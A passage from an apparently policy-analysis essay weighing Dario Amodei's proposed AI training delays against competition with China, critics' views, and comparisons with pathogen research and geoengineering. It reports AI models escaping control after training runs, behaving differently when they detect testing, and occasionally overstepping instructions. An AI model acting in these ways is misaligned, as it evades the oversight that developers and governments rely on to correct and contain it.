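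Governments have even less evidence to judge by. A Chinese official who reads about $725 billion of American investment could easily conclude that the United States is racing for military advantage, although companies are spending most of the money to win customers. A call to slow down is ambiguous too. Amodei wants American companies to take more care, but he also wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and to cut off China's remote use of data centres. He argues that a bigger lead would give American companies time to be careful, but Chinese officials could see the plan as an attempt to stay ahead.

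In September the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, which Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Axios and *The Express Tribune*. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, which is a real danger after July, but it can't show either country what the other is training.

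### The case against slowing down

Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei has also said that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is nine months, and a 90-day wait delays each American generation by three months while China doesn't wait, the lead disappears after three generations.

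That is close to the worst case, because under Amodei's proposal only the new model couldn't help with research during the wait. People and older models could carry on, so each generation would lose less than three months. A lead is also worth less if the leader can't control what it builds. American companies don't help their country by building a dangerous system first if that system then attacks American networks.

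Delay also postpones benefits, including better security. A model that finds unknown flaws can help people repair them, and criminals won't wait for a safety review to finish. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access to a model like Astra, but a weaker one for rushing to train the next model before anyone knows how to contain it.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei does not say how to control the officials who would have the power to stop AI. He also thinks that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let them keep competitors out. Amodei runs one of those laboratories, so his proposals deserve suspicion on this point. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says they were poorly received outside his company. Congress could reduce these problems by applying the strictest rules only to the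 most capable models and letting courts review decisions to block them. A few large companies would still have a lot of influence over the details.

Other critics think slowing down isn't nearly enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. They want it used eventually, because they expect AI much more capable than people would probably escape control and cause human extinction.

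Most people who favour a slower pace don't share that forecast, but they can accept part of the argument, because being able to stop is valuable even if a halt will probably be unnecessary. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. They also think an adequate understanding of AI might take decades, and a worldwide halt would have to survive many changes of government in that time.

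Amodei's position depends on whether safeguards can catch up during short delays. The events of 2026 only partly support it. OpenAI used its pauses to find and fix weaknesses, but a model got out again less than a month after the company restarted its largest training run.

### Where comparisons with biology and geoengineering fail

Amodei dislikes the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully companies work. The risk of pathogen research also depends on how carefully it is done, as the dispute between Fouchier and Lipsitch over laboratory accidents showed. In other ways, AI is a poor match for the older examples.

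Researchers can test an AI model thousands of times in a simulation, whereas nobody can repeat an experiment on the climate or safely make even one mirror bacterium. But models may behave differently if they detect that they are being tested, and under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should watch for this. Tests can also miss rare failures, which matter more in software that people use constantly. If a model oversteps its instructions in one task out of 100,000, then 1,000 tests have about a 99% chance of finding no failures, but a million tasks will include about ten.

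A company can switch off a model on its own computers, an option nobody has with an escaped virus. It keeps that advantage only while it controls the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards. A stolen model needs only suitable computers to do harm, whereas a virus designed on a computer, which US pathogen policy mostly exempts, must first be made in a laboratory.

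Frontier training still takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes it easier to detect than a small biology laboratory. Barnett and Scher think governments could use this need for chips to monitor and restrict training, though they warn that it may not last. The purpose of the chips is harder to identify than that of aircraft spraying sulphur, because a data centre used to train a dangerous model may look much like one used to answer customers' questions.

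Frontier AI is also much more locked in than mirror bacteria or solar geoengineering. It already has paying customers, shareholders and governments that rely on it for defence, so a regulator who wants to stop a training run has to take something away from people who are using it now.
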